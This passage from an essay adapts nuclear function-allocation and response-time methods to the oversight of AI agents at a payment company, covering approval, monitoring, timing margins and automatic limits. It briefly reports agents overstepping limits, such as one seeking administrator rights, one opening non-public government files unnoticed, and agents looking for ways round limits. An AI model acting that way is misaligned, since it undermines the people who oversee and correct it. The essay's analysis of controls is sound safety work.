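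Pulliam and colleagues mainly blamed the lack of an accepted method and a professional tradition. That explanation looks weaker now, because researchers at Idaho National Laboratory still found few published US cases in 2022, after decades of guidance. Companies may have done good work without publishing it, but nobody can use unpublished work to show that the method succeeds. Pulliam and colleagues also thought good designs had probably become harder to achieve since the 1960s.

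Fuld's objection may be less serious for an AI agent than for a reactor. Much of a reactor's allocation is built into equipment that is expensive to change, whereas the payment company can change an agent's permissions in minutes. It can therefore keep allocation as a separate decision and revise it often. This makes the method easier to use, but the resulting assignments may not be better.

In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett set out five requirements for a good allocation. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its functions, and all of them together. The allocation must rely on realistic teamwork and suit the changing demands of the work, and it should result from deliberate design decisions.

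Scoring each function separately tests only whether a person or machine can perform that function. An engineer might score 8 for judging firewall changes and 8 for restoring databases, but do both badly during an attack that requires forty firewall changes and a restored database. The second phase of the 1983 method partly addresses this problem by testing people's combined workload in each state of the plant. The payment company would need to test workload separately for a quiet night, the daily settlement and a major attack.

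The researchers at the US nuclear regulator examined 123 publications on function allocation, nearly all later than the 1983 method. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* reports that few of them mentioned Fitts's list, but most still showed its influence by giving routine work to machines and decisions to people. The publications overwhelmingly favoured a moderate degree of automation, and 111 discussed ways to keep people in the loop.

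This is only modest support for human approval of AI, because a count of recommendations doesn't show that following them reduces accidents. Many of the recommendations also depend on the assumption that machines can't exercise judgment or develop expertise, which companies need to retest as models improve. The review excluded research on driving, where shared control is common. It concluded that traditional methods were insufficient for plants that combine operators, AI and passive protection, and proposed using simulators to test different allocations. The payment company could do the same with a copy of its servers before giving the agent access to the real ones.

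### Rights, accountability and dignity

Designers can't use function allocation to judge reasons for a human decision that have nothing to do with performance, such as dignity, but they can include those reasons once somebody with the authority to do so has adopted them. The nuclear methods already include such reasons. Pulliam and colleagues say a function must go to a person when a law or labour agreement requires it. They also insist that people keep ultimate control of a plant because machines exist to serve human purposes. This reason concerns who should be in charge, so it would still apply however much the machine improved. The IAEA's experts treat regulations as generally "immutable", but they let social and cultural factors influence how much weight designers give to automation.

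A designer could therefore enter dignity as a fixed constraint or as a weighted criterion. The difference can decide the outcome. Suppose a bank must choose who decides whether to refuse a mortgage, and it gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and dignity a weight of 0.3. With invented scores out of 10, the totals might be:

- Loan officer: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9
- AI system: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2

The bank would choose the officer. But if a better model raised the system's accuracy score to 10, the system's total would rise to 7.6 and the bank would choose it instead. The applicant would lose the human decision even though the reason for having one hadn't changed. If applicants have a right to a human decision, weighting is the wrong way to represent that right, because a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh it.

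A fixed constraint avoids this problem, but its harms can go unnoticed. If an officer must approve every refusal, applicants may wait weeks, and some may lose the house they wanted to buy. An officer may also be more biased than the system. The bank should estimate these harms so that legislators or managers can reconsider the constraint, but the system's designers shouldn't quietly relax it to reduce them.

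People might also add too many constraints. If engineers called their jobs a matter of dignity and managers called their preferences a matter of accountability, constraints would soon determine every allocation. The bank could limit this by recording who imposed each constraint, on what authority, and when they will review it. It could treat lesser interests, such as customers' preference for a friendly voice, as weighted criteria instead. Pulliam and colleagues let crew and management preferences settle cases in which people and machines would both do well.

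In the 1983 method, even when the law requires a person to do a job, the team must check that a person can do it. If an officer has only two minutes to examine a 90-page mortgage file, assigning the decision to the officer doesn't satisfy the method and is unlikely to do much for the applicant's dignity. The bank has to give the officer more time, shorten the file or change the function in some other way.

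The reason for a constraint also affects which person has to act, and when. Accountability may require only that somebody with real authority answers for the system. Pulliam and colleagues treat an automatic safety feature that operators can't fully control as allocated to the people who designed and built it. Similarly, a named bank director could answer for the rules under which a system grants small overdrafts, without approving any of the overdrafts. A right to be heard requires more than the director's approval of the rules, because somebody must listen to the particular applicant and be able to change the decision.

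## Choosing between approval, monitoring and other kinds of human involvement

If a company assigns a function to both a person and a machine, it still has to decide what the person does. An engineer working with an AI agent on firewall changes could approve each change, watch the changes as they happen, or start the agent and check the result. ONR gives its inspectors seven example forms of control, ranging from a person doing everything to a machine working unnoticed. A person approves the machine's proposed actions in only one of them, advisory sequenced automation.

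### ONR's seven forms

The table applies the seven forms to the payment company's servers. ONR allows companies to use a different set if it suits the application better.

| Form | Equivalent for the servers | What the engineer must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full local manual control | An engineer repairs a server at the machine | Notice the problem, decide and act | The engineer is slow, tired or mistaken |
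| Remote manual control | An engineer types commands from home | The same, using only remote data | The engineer trusts a frozen reading |
| Remote manual control mediated by technology | An engineer types commands, and an AI system blocks any that exceed set limits | Know what the system can and can't block | The engineer takes more risks, expecting the system to catch mistakes |
| Manually initiated sequenced automation | An engineer tells the agent to run a fixed series of steps | Notice the need, start the steps and confirm that they worked | The engineer starts too late |
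| Advisory sequenced automation | The agent proposes a firewall change, and an engineer permits it or makes it | Judge the proposal | The engineer agrees without checking |
| Transparent full-automatic control | The agent restarts a server and reports when it starts and finishes | Read the reports and step in if necessary | The engineer stops reading the reports |
| Opaque full-automatic control | The agent reads logs all day without reporting each time | Know that the agent does this, and test it | The agent stops, and nobody notices |

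In ONR's description of advisory sequenced automation, the operator "permits or carries out this action", and an AI agent needs different access in each case. If the engineer only permits a firewall change, the agent's account must be able to make it, and the company relies on software to block the change until the engineer agrees. If the engineer makes the change, the agent doesn't need that access. Having the engineer do it takes longer, but a fault in the approval software can't let the change through. The company might use this option only for the few actions it could never undo.

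Approval also doesn't help when the agent fails to recognize that action is needed, however skilled the engineer is. The engineer sees only what the agent proposes, so if the agent misses an attack, the engineer has nothing to review. The company needs a separate alarm for attacks the agent misses.

Manually initiated automation also puts a person in the loop, because nothing happens until the engineer starts it. In a nuclear plant the steps are normally fixed, so an operator who starts the sequence has in effect agreed to all of them. An AI agent told to "make the payment page faster" chooses its own steps, which might include removing a security check. An instruction should therefore count as agreement only if the company has fixed the steps beforehand. Otherwise, the company must choose a form of human involvement for each kind of action the agent might take.

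ONR's examples don't include a veto, in which the agent carries out an action after a delay unless someone objects. The company should record a veto as monitoring, because the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

### Silent automation and the command role

ONR also lists principles for automated functions. Automation should be understandable, and it should not act or fail silently. It should leave operators in command where practicable. It should fail "gracefully", which means that an operator has enough time to respond. Designers must also assume that operators will come to rely on automation that works well.

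ONR defines silent action as automation whose existence is completely unknown to the operator, so the principle about silent action doesn't rule out opaque control, which is on ONR's own list. The payment company's engineers therefore need to know that the agent reads logs and to get an alarm if it stops, but they don't need a message every time it reads one.

Two transport accidents show why these principles matter. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a research report for the US nuclear regulator, describes a 2009 collision on the Washington Metro. A faulty track circuit failed to detect a slow-moving train. The automatic system stopped that train but kept sending speed commands to the one behind it, and nine people died in the collision. In the same year, the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 failed and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand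 at high altitude. All 228 people on board died, and investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had only lost their airspeed readings. The Metro's automation gave no sign that it had failed, while the Air France pilots could tell that the autopilot had disconnected but had too little time to work out what was happening.

O'Hara and Higgins compare these accidents with problems researchers had identified by the early 1980s, including complacency, loss of skill and confusion about what the automation is doing. They conclude that automation has improved much faster than the ways people work with it. Their examples come from aircraft and trains, where a person has to take control of a moving vehicle. Approving a firewall change is easier than that, but an engineer who has to take over a half-finished repair at night is in a similar position to those pilots.

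An engineer can keep the command role without approving everything. An engineer who can suspend the agent, narrow its permitted range and take over a repair is in command, even if the agent restarts servers by itself. Someone who approves every action but sees only a stream of proposals and an "agree" button has much less control.

### How nuclear regulators treat AI in their own plants

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's ONR and the US NRC set out a common view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort uses of AI into four categories by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. They don't put numbers on either scale, and they present the paper as neither a requirement nor guidance.

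Two of the categories cover AI whose failure could significantly affect safety or security. If the AI has little autonomy, such as a tool that helps design a safety system, people can verify its output before anyone acts on it. The regulators want this verification to be robust because a hidden error could do serious damage later. If the AI has more autonomy, such as an algorithm that controls or protects a reactor, verification may be technically possible but too slow. In that case either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't, and the regulators don't suggest adding a human approver.

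In the other two categories, failure has little or no direct effect on safety, but the regulators still advise caution. In their example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which forces the reactor to shut down too and puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems. The payment company could likewise underestimate the risk of an agent that only recommends which alarms to switch off.

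The three regulators also say that reactor operators can memorise the logic of the conventional circuits they use now and usually notice when one malfunctions. Operators can't do this with most modern AI, so they may distrust it or accept everything it produces. The regulators add that nobody has a method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They therefore expect safety to come mostly from the system around the AI, such as conventional software that limits its output.

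ONR commissioned a more detailed study, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), though it isn't official ONR guidance. The consultancy describes four levels of autonomy:

- Information: the AI supplies facts and a person interprets them. It may leave out something important, which is harder to notice than a false statement.
- Advice: a person must actively accept each suggested action. People may come to rely on the AI too much, or ignore it after too many false alarms.
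- Limited control: the AI takes simple actions within limits, and a person can intervene or veto them. Small changes in its input may cause unstable or inconsistent output.
- Full autonomy: the AI plans long sequences of actions across several systems. Nobody can list all the possible sequences, so a monitor may notice a dangerous one only after it has begun.

Adelard puts AI agents at the last level, and expects nuclear companies to use fully autonomous AI only where it has no safety significance or where outside constraints make all its possible behaviour safe. It considers human-in-the-loop "the most realistic case" for AI in nuclear work. For more critical uses, or when a company first introduces a system, it suggests human-in-command, in which the AI performs only specified tasks and only on request.

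This preference for human involvement is hard to reconcile with ONR's principle of minimising dependence on human action. Adelard prefers it because it thinks an AI component is very unlikely to earn enough confidence by itself, so a person becomes one of the protections around a weak component. But Adelard notes that companies may buy AI to increase output or to employ less skilled staff. If the payment company replaced its senior engineers with cheaper staff because it had an agent, it would weaken the protection it was relying on.

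Adelard also describes a reversed arrangement, in which a person makes the decision and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees, but the person has the final say. The payment company could use this for firewall changes that its engineers write themselves. It would gain a second check without giving the agent any power to act, though engineers might become careless if they expected the agent to find their errors.

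The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its own five-level scale in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, running from no AI (level 0) through insight, collaboration and operation to full autonomy (level 4). Approval belongs at level 2, collaboration, where the AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and these are "vetted and carried out by a human decisionmaker". This is the stricter version of ONR's advisory form, because the person also performs the action. At level 3, the AI acts under human oversight. NRC says higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

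The plan also separates automation from autonomy. A reactor protection system is automation, because it acts when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers have set. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. ONR's seven forms don't make this distinction. Transparent automatic control could cover both a conventional program that restarts any server after three failed checks and an AI agent that decides when to restart one, but the company would need much more evidence to justify using the agent.

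In October 2024, the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, one gap is in the guidance on keeping control rooms habitable, which might need to focus on protecting equipment if AI ran a plant without people. The NRC held a public workshop in September 2026 on its own uses of AI and its regulatory progress.

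AI systems that a regulator has approved for a safety role are harder to find. In 2024 the three regulators reported limited experience with AI in safety and security applications. NRC's current overview of its AI work describes research, workshops and cooperation with other countries, but no such approval. The nuclear industry therefore doesn't yet have a long record of people successfully supervising AI in reactors, though companies outside it can still use its reasoning about human involvement.

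### A scheme that matches oversight to risk

Schemes from outside the nuclear industry often base the form of oversight directly on the level of risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, rate an AI system on two scales. Model influence is how much weight the AI's output has compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, given the severity and likelihood of harm and whether anyone would detect the error first.

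A matrix combines the two ratings, and the result determines the oversight:

| Example | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | Human-in-command: a loan officer makes the final decision |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | Human-in-the-loop: a teacher or counsellor reviews the prediction before acting |
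| Scheduling a clinic's appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Human-on-the-loop: staff monitor the system and intervene when something goes wrong |

The matrix has an advantage over ONR's guide, which lists forms of control but gives no rule for choosing between them. A small company could complete the matrix in an afternoon. Kandikatla and Radeljić also include harms that nuclear engineers rarely have to consider, such as unfair lending and the stigma of being labelled a weak student. They accept that requiring a human in the loop for every system would be slow and burdensome.

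The terms are less clear than they appear in the matrix. Kandikatla and Radeljić put loan approval under human-in-command in their worked example, but say elsewhere that credit approval typically needs human-in-the-loop review. Their definition of human-in-command also differs from Adelard's. Theirs covers a loan officer who rules on the AI's recommendations, but Adelard would also expect the AI to wait until the officer asked for one. A company that copied the label without the definition could end up with either arrangement.

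The influence rating can also change with the oversight. The AI's score has less influence when a loan officer also interviews applicants and reads their accounts than when the officer has no time to do so. The company therefore has to know how the officer will work before it can give the rating that is supposed to determine the officer's role.

The most serious problem with Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix is that it always calls for more human involvement as risk rises, whether or not a person can provide it. They want a person to confirm or command safety-critical manoeuvres by autonomous vehicles, such as avoiding a collision, but a passenger asked to approve emergency braking would probably not respond in time. They recognise that oversight causes delay in emergencies, yet their matrix does not consider how much time is available. It would probably rate the response to a flood of a million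 hostile requests a second as high risk, because bad filtering could cut off thousands of customers, and therefore put an engineer in command.

A nuclear designer would automate that filter and put independent limits on it. When the risk is high, a designer using the nuclear method can add a person, remove the AI, restrict what it can do or change the function. The matrix would be a useful first step for finding the functions that need this analysis, but it would be a poor way to complete the analysis.

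### Which of the server agent's actions need approval

The payment company can choose a form of human involvement for each of its agent's functions. It first asks whether it could tolerate every mistake the agent might make within the technical limits. If so, the agent can act alone. If not, the company asks whether an engineer has information or skill that the agent lacks, which would make approval worthwhile. The table splits some functions because the answer depends on the circumstances.

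| Function | Form | Reason | Approval requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read server logs | Opaque automatic | Constant notices would bury important messages | No |
| Detect an intrusion | Transparent automatic | Attacks can begin when no engineer is watching | No |
| Diagnose a fault | Transparent automatic | A wrong diagnosis changes nothing until someone acts on it | No |
| Choose a repair within the permitted range | Transparent automatic | The company has already tested these repairs | No |
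| Choose any other repair | Advisory | Nobody knows how well the agent does it | Yes |
| Restart a web server outside the daily settlement | Transparent automatic | A restart within the limits rarely does harm | No |
| Restart a web server during settlement | Advisory | An engineer can ask the bank which payments are still in progress | Yes |
| Change a firewall rule | Advisory | An engineer can phone a partner bank about strange traffic | Yes |
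| Release tested code to one server in fifty | Transparent automatic | Software restores the old version if payments fail | No |
| Release the code to the other servers | Manually initiated | An engineer knows when the business is ready for the change | No, because the engineer starts a fixed sequence |
| Move old records to a locked archive | Transparent automatic | The company can reverse the move for ninety days | No |
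| Erase archived records permanently | Advisory, and an engineer does the erasing | Nobody can undo it | Yes |

Four kinds of action need human approval: repairs outside the permitted range, restarts during settlement, firewall changes and permanent erasure. This list leaves out many important tasks. Detecting intrusions, for example, is at least as important as restarting a server, but an engineer's approval would add nothing to it. A company with weaker backups or less reliable tests would need a longer list.

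Each approval requirement also has to specify what the engineer will see. Adelard warns that explanations help only if they are correct and understandable, and that current methods for explaining AI output don't achieve this. For a firewall change, the company should show the engineer the original traffic records and the partner bank's phone number as well as the agent's argument for blocking the address. Before approving the erasure of records, the engineer needs the legal retention dates from a source other than the agent. Adelard also expects people who take responsibility for an AI's output to be able to do the task themselves, at least with conventional tools, so a night-shift manager who has never written a firewall rule shouldn't approve one.

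The company could require more approvals at first and remove some later. For the first month with a new model, an engineer might approve every restart while the company compares the agent's proposals with what the engineer would have done. The company should decide beforehand what results would justify letting the agent act alone. Otherwise it may drop the requirement just because the engineers are tired of it.

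Restarting a server needs particular care because the form of human involvement changes when settlement begins. O'Hara and Higgins studied automation that changes its role during operation and found that it generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. But they also describe the 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco, which killed three passengers. The pilots thought the automatic throttle was controlling their airspeed, but it was in a "hold" mode, so nobody was controlling the airspeed. An engineer who is used to seeing the agent restart servers could similarly assume during settlement that a restart is under way when the agent is waiting for permission. The screen should show clearly that the agent is waiting, and an alarm should sound if nobody answers.

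## Checking whether a person can act in time

An engineer who gets an alarm may still respond too late, however clear the screen is. Nuclear designers check for this by comparing two periods. The time available runs from the start of a problem to the last moment when someone can prevent the harm. The time required is how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. If the time required is longer than the time available, or leaves too little margin, the designers have to automate the response or change the plant.

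Whether a person can act in time to prevent harm from an AI agent depends on when they get involved. Someone who intervenes after the agent has acted must do so before the harm occurs. If the agent has to wait for approval before acting, the person has enough time unless the delay itself causes harm or requests arrive faster than people can review them.

### The 30-minute rule

Under principle ESS.8 in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), automatic systems should handle fast faults ("typically less than 30 minutes") without human help. If people eventually have to support a safety system, the company must show under ESS.9 that the system can run unaided for long enough. For example, a cooling tank might need enough water to last until operators can refill it.

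The 30 minutes is a design rule, not a measurement of how fast operators respond. According to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), it is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. Designers must therefore build safety systems large enough to last through that period. During it, operators may start a safety system early or try to revive one that has failed, but they must not be able to switch off a working one while the plant still needs it.

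In some circumstances, ONR accepts a claim that a person will respond in less than 30 minutes. A company can claim this for a crane driver because the driver is already controlling the load, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. An engineer watching a code release with a stop button at hand is in a similar position, unlike an engineer asleep at home. For work outside the control room, IAEA guidance suggests a minimum of 60 minutes, and ONR expects companies to include time for communication and travel.

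The rule may soon become more flexible. In the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the principle on automatic initiation no longer contains a number. The supporting text keeps about 30 minutes for power reactors, "unless appropriately justified". ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave 18 September as the closing date for comments and said the final version was expected in December 2026.

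### Calculating the margin

ONR sets out the comparison as a timeline. Suppose a reactor pump fails and an alarm sounds two minutes later. The company estimates that operators will need 20 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, so they will be ready at minute 22, but under the 30-minute rule it can't claim any action before minute 32. If starting a backup pump takes eight minutes, the operators finish at minute 40. If the backup has to start by minute 55 to keep the plant safe, the margin is 15 minutes.

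If the backup had to start by minute 35, the claim would fail, even though the operators might well finish at minute 30. And if the diagnosis took 45 minutes, the operators would start at minute 47 and finish at minute 55, leaving no margin. In symbols, let A be the time of the alarm, P the time when operators are ready, E the time they need to carry out the action, and L the latest time at which the action can still work. The test is:

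max(A + 30, P) + E < L

The company must calculate A and L from how the plant and its equipment behave. It can estimate P and E by analysing the task, running simulations or watching operators. ONR wants cautious estimates that include time for operators to finish what they were doing and make sense of the alarms. It also expects companies to check whether a small delay would make the outcome much worse. ONR allows a company to rely on an operator's action only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, suitable training and, at existing plants, written procedures.

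The United States has similar tests. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum response times for operators' safety actions after certain faults. If an action is needed sooner, the plant's designers have to automate it. For actions that operators take by hand during a fire, the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852; Kolaczkowski, 2007) distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions, which requires some extra time.

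Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* lists the quantities US fire analysts use to calculate that extra time, or margin. They start with the time between the reactor's shutdown and the outcome they want to prevent, then subtract the delay before operators get a cue, the typical time operators take to respond to it, and the time operators need to operate the equipment.

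These estimates take a lot of work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's review under NUREG-1852, is 98 pages long and covers only single fires outside the control room. It includes estimates of how quickly smoke detectors respond, sketches of the fire areas, and photographs of the equipment operators would have to reach.

A payment company shouldn't copy the 30 minutes, since regulators chose it for power reactors, which can fail in many complicated ways. ONR lets simpler nuclear facilities argue for a different figure. The company can measure its own figure by introducing faults into a copy of its servers on different nights, without warning, and timing how long engineers take to stop the agent. It should then plan around the slow responses, because engineers would take longer than the average on about half of the nights.

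### Stopping an agent that has already acted

Suppose the company's server agent misreads a retention rule and starts deleting current customer records at 50 a second. An alarm takes 60 seconds to sound. An engineer then takes 90 seconds to log in and see what is happening, 60 seconds to decide that the deletions are wrong, and 30 seconds to suspend the agent. By then, four minutes have passed and the agent has deleted 12,000 records.

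The company can also calculate the time available from the loss it could tolerate. If staff could reconstruct 1,000 records from other sources, then at 50 deletions a second the company would have 20 seconds to stop the agent. An engineer who needs four minutes couldn't stop it in time, and better training would hardly help, because the alarm alone takes 60 seconds. If the agent deleted only two records a second, the company would have 500 seconds, more than twice as long as the engineer needs.

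Suspending the agent may not end the harm either. ONR counts the time a safety system needs to take effect after an operator starts it. An agent may already have given the database a long deletion job that will keep running after the agent's account is closed. The company's drill should therefore run until the deletions stop, not just until the engineer presses the button.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or about $10 million a minute. It had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which penalised the firm in 2013, Knight bought or sold hundreds of millions of shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

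Knight's staff were at work and knew something was wrong, but they couldn't find the cause quickly enough. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses. The 30-minute rule is meant to prevent this kind of early mistake. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

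Knight's program followed fixed instructions. An AI agent may be harder to diagnose because an engineer has to work out what it was trying to do as well as what it did. Several incidents in 2026 involved many AI agents acting together, and in such cases a person has far more activity to understand in the same few minutes.

### When nobody notices

The engineer in the deletion example gets an alarm after one minute, but sometimes no alarm sounds at all. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. Even if someone at the company could have stopped the agent in ten seconds, nobody knew for weeks that it needed to be stopped.

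The starting point for measuring response time can hide such a delay. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when operators are alerted, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts them from the event that causes the fault. At a reactor, the two moments are often close together because instruments monitor the plant constantly, and ONR requires companies to state the gap between them. A company running an AI agent could measure only how fast its engineers answer alarms, report an excellent response time, and still discover a breach two months late, so it should measure from when the agent acts.

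Faster detection would not always help. A person may have less than a second to stop an agent from reading a confidential file and passing the contents to someone outside, and nobody can reverse the disclosure afterward. The company therefore has to protect the file beforehand. It could give the agent no access, or have software block access until a person agrees.

### Approving an action beforehand

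If the agent had to ask before deleting the 12,000 records, they would still exist whether a person took four minutes, four hours or a weekend to reply. Prior approval therefore suits actions such as permanently erasing archived records, where a day's delay only means storing them for another day.

But requiring approval delays an action only until the engineer agrees to it. If the engineer approves a script that turns out to delete the wrong table, the records disappear as quickly as they would have without approval, and somebody again has four minutes of work to do in 20 seconds. The company could reduce this risk by having the engineer approve a first batch of 100 deletions and check the result before approving the rest. Each approval should also expire, because a server restart approved at 4 p.m. may be dangerous by 4:40 if the daily settlement with banks has begun.

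Waiting is harmful when the agent is responding to something already going wrong. Suppose an attacker is copying 20 customer records a second, and the agent asks permission to block the connection. The attacker would copy 3,600 records during a three-minute review. The company might instead let software block unknown addresses immediately for 15 minutes, and ask an engineer whether to extend the block. Even a short block on a partner bank's address could stop genuine payments, so the company would have to compare the damage from waiting with the damage from a mistaken block.

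People who must decide quickly may approve something terrible. In March 2003, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and poor communications limited what they knew about other aircraft. The board thought that, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

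Shortage of time is also why US policy exempts some supervised weapons for time-critical defence from senior review. But automatic firing would not have saved the Tornado, because the machine had made the original mistake. A reactor's automatic shutdown is easier to justify, since an unnecessary shutdown usually costs money rather than lives. The payment company likewise has a good case for suspending its agent automatically, because a suspension normally does little damage, and a weaker case for letting the agent automatically shut off a customer's account.

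### How many reviewers approval takes

Approval also fails when there are too few people to give it. The number of reviewers a company needs is:

requests per hour × minutes per review ÷ (60 × share of working time spent reviewing)

Suppose the agents at a large company make 120 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to review. That is 360 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy six people without a pause. Nobody can keep that up for long, and if reviewers spend 70% of their time on reviews, the company needs nine people (6 ÷ 0.7, rounded up). Agents also work at night and at weekends, so keeping nine reviewers on duty all week would take 38 employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness.

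If the company had only five reviewers working constantly, they could handle 100 requests an hour, and the backlog would grow by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than an hour and a half. The reviewers could clear the queue by spending less time on each request, but they may then catch fewer errors.

The company would do better to ask for fewer approvals. If only 5% of the requests needed approval, reviewers would get six an hour, or 18 minutes of work, and one person could handle them. The other 95% would have to be actions the company had already tested and placed within the agent's permitted range. It should choose the 5% by how much harm a mistake could do, because a random 5% would leave most of the dangerous actions without approval.

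One reviewer is enough only if the requests are spread out. During an attack, when delay does the most harm, the agent might propose 40 firewall changes within a minute. If each review takes three minutes, the last change would wait two hours for a decision. The company should therefore calculate its staffing for the busiest hour it expects as well as for an average one. If it can't afford enough reviewers for that hour, it needs another safeguard for those actions.

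### What nuclear designers do when time is short

When a person can't act in time, nuclear designers normally add a protection system rather than a second person or a louder alarm. The system measures a few conditions and acts by itself when one of them passes a limit. ONR says it is meant to avoid situations in which a fault could lead directly to an accident with nothing able to prevent it.

People keep the slower part of the job. ONR gives the example of a measurement with two alarm levels. At "High", the plant is still within its normal limits, and an operator can correct the trend. At "High High", a safety system acts automatically, and the operator gets an alarm showing what the system has done. The payment company could similarly alert an engineer when the agent deletes records faster than usual, and automatically suspend the agent's account if it reaches five times the usual rate.

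ONR expects such a system to differ from ordinary control equipment. It should be separate from the rest of the plant and share no equipment with it, so that one failure can't disable both. It should do nothing except protect the plant. Its design should be simple, go to a safe state when it fails, and reveal its own faults as they occur. Staff should be able to change its limits only through secured procedures, and it should not reset itself after acting.

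ONR also asks for tests of every function in safety systems that depend on software. People who took no part in designing the system should devise the on-site demonstration that it works. Someone outside the payment company's server team could do the equivalent by running a script that tries to delete 10,000 records from a copy of the database, then counting how many are left.

Knight had a limit that might have served this purpose. The account that collected the unwanted shares was supposed to hold no more than $2 million in positions, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any software that could stop its orders. The firm ended up with more than $6 billion in unwanted positions. A simple program could have refused new orders above the limit without any information about the old code on the eighth server.

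### Automatic limits for AI agents

Limits of this kind are already familiar in AI governance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) lists "budget and breaker" among seven functions for controlling AI systems. The table shows four limits that the payment company could use.

| Limit | Example for the server agent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
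| Spending cap | Software refuses any purchase of computing power that would take the day's total above €500 | Damage that costs nothing to cause, such as a deletion |
| Rate limit | The database accepts no more than two deletions a second | One deletion of a vital record |
| Automatic halt | Software suspends the agent if more than 2% of payments fail | Harm that doesn't make payments fail |
| Delayed execution | Deletions take effect after an hour unless an engineer cancels them | A mistake that nobody notices within the hour |

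Rate limits and delays give people more time to respond, which can make monitoring a reasonable safeguard where it would otherwise be useless. With the rate limit in the table, the company would lose 480 records instead of 12,000 in the four minutes an engineer needs to respond, and it could reconstruct up to 1,000. Spending caps and automatic halts protect the company even if no engineer responds.

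All four have drawbacks. With a limit of two deletions a second, deleting a million expired records would take nearly six days. The company could let an engineer raise the limit for that job. Requiring approval would be sensible here because the request would be rare and the engineer would have plenty of time to examine it. A halt can also do damage if it interrupts the agent halfway through changing a database. To make halting safe, the company would have to divide such work into steps that each leave the database usable.

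The limits must cover all the agents together, because twenty agents that can each spend €500 a day can spend €10,000 between them. The agents must also be unable to change the limits. Unlike water in a cooling pipe, an agent may look for a way around an obstacle, as the bug-fixing agent did when it tried to obtain administrator rights. The software that enforces a limit therefore needs its own account and credentials, which the agent can't access.

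### Harm that is hard to measure

A reactor's protection system works because engineers know which measurements indicate danger. ONR wants those measurements to relate directly and unambiguously to what the plant is doing. For instance, if cooling water has to flow, the system should measure the flow itself rather than infer it from the power supplied to the pump. Where no direct measurement exists, engineers have to choose one with a known relationship to the fault.

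Many harmful actions by an AI agent have no such measurement. The payment company can measure the volume of the agent's activity fairly easily, but the harm often depends on what the data mean and who receives them. An ordinary overnight backup may send a million times more data than the theft of 200 passwords. A limit of 100 files an hour wouldn't prevent an agent from opening a single file it shouldn't see.

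Some harm appears only in the pattern of many decisions. Suppose a bank's scoring system handles 2,000 loan applications a day, 200 of them from a minority group. It normally refuses 30% of applicants in every group, but a fault raises the rate for the minority group to 33%. No single refusal would look wrong. A standard statistical test would need about 11 days of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then the bank would have wrongly refused about 66 people. An officer with a stop button couldn't have prevented those refusals, and neither could an automatic halt that relied on the same data.

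Normal behaviour is also less stable than at a reactor. The company's servers may handle five times as many payments on a busy shopping day, and a new model may use twice as many commands to solve the same problem. If the limits are too tight, they will keep stopping useful work, and engineers will be tempted to loosen them. ONR expects designs to guard against unnecessary activation, for example by having several independent channels vote on whether to act. The company could suspend the agent only when two of three signals, such as deletions, failed payments and outgoing traffic, are abnormal, but it would then miss a theft that affected only the traffic.

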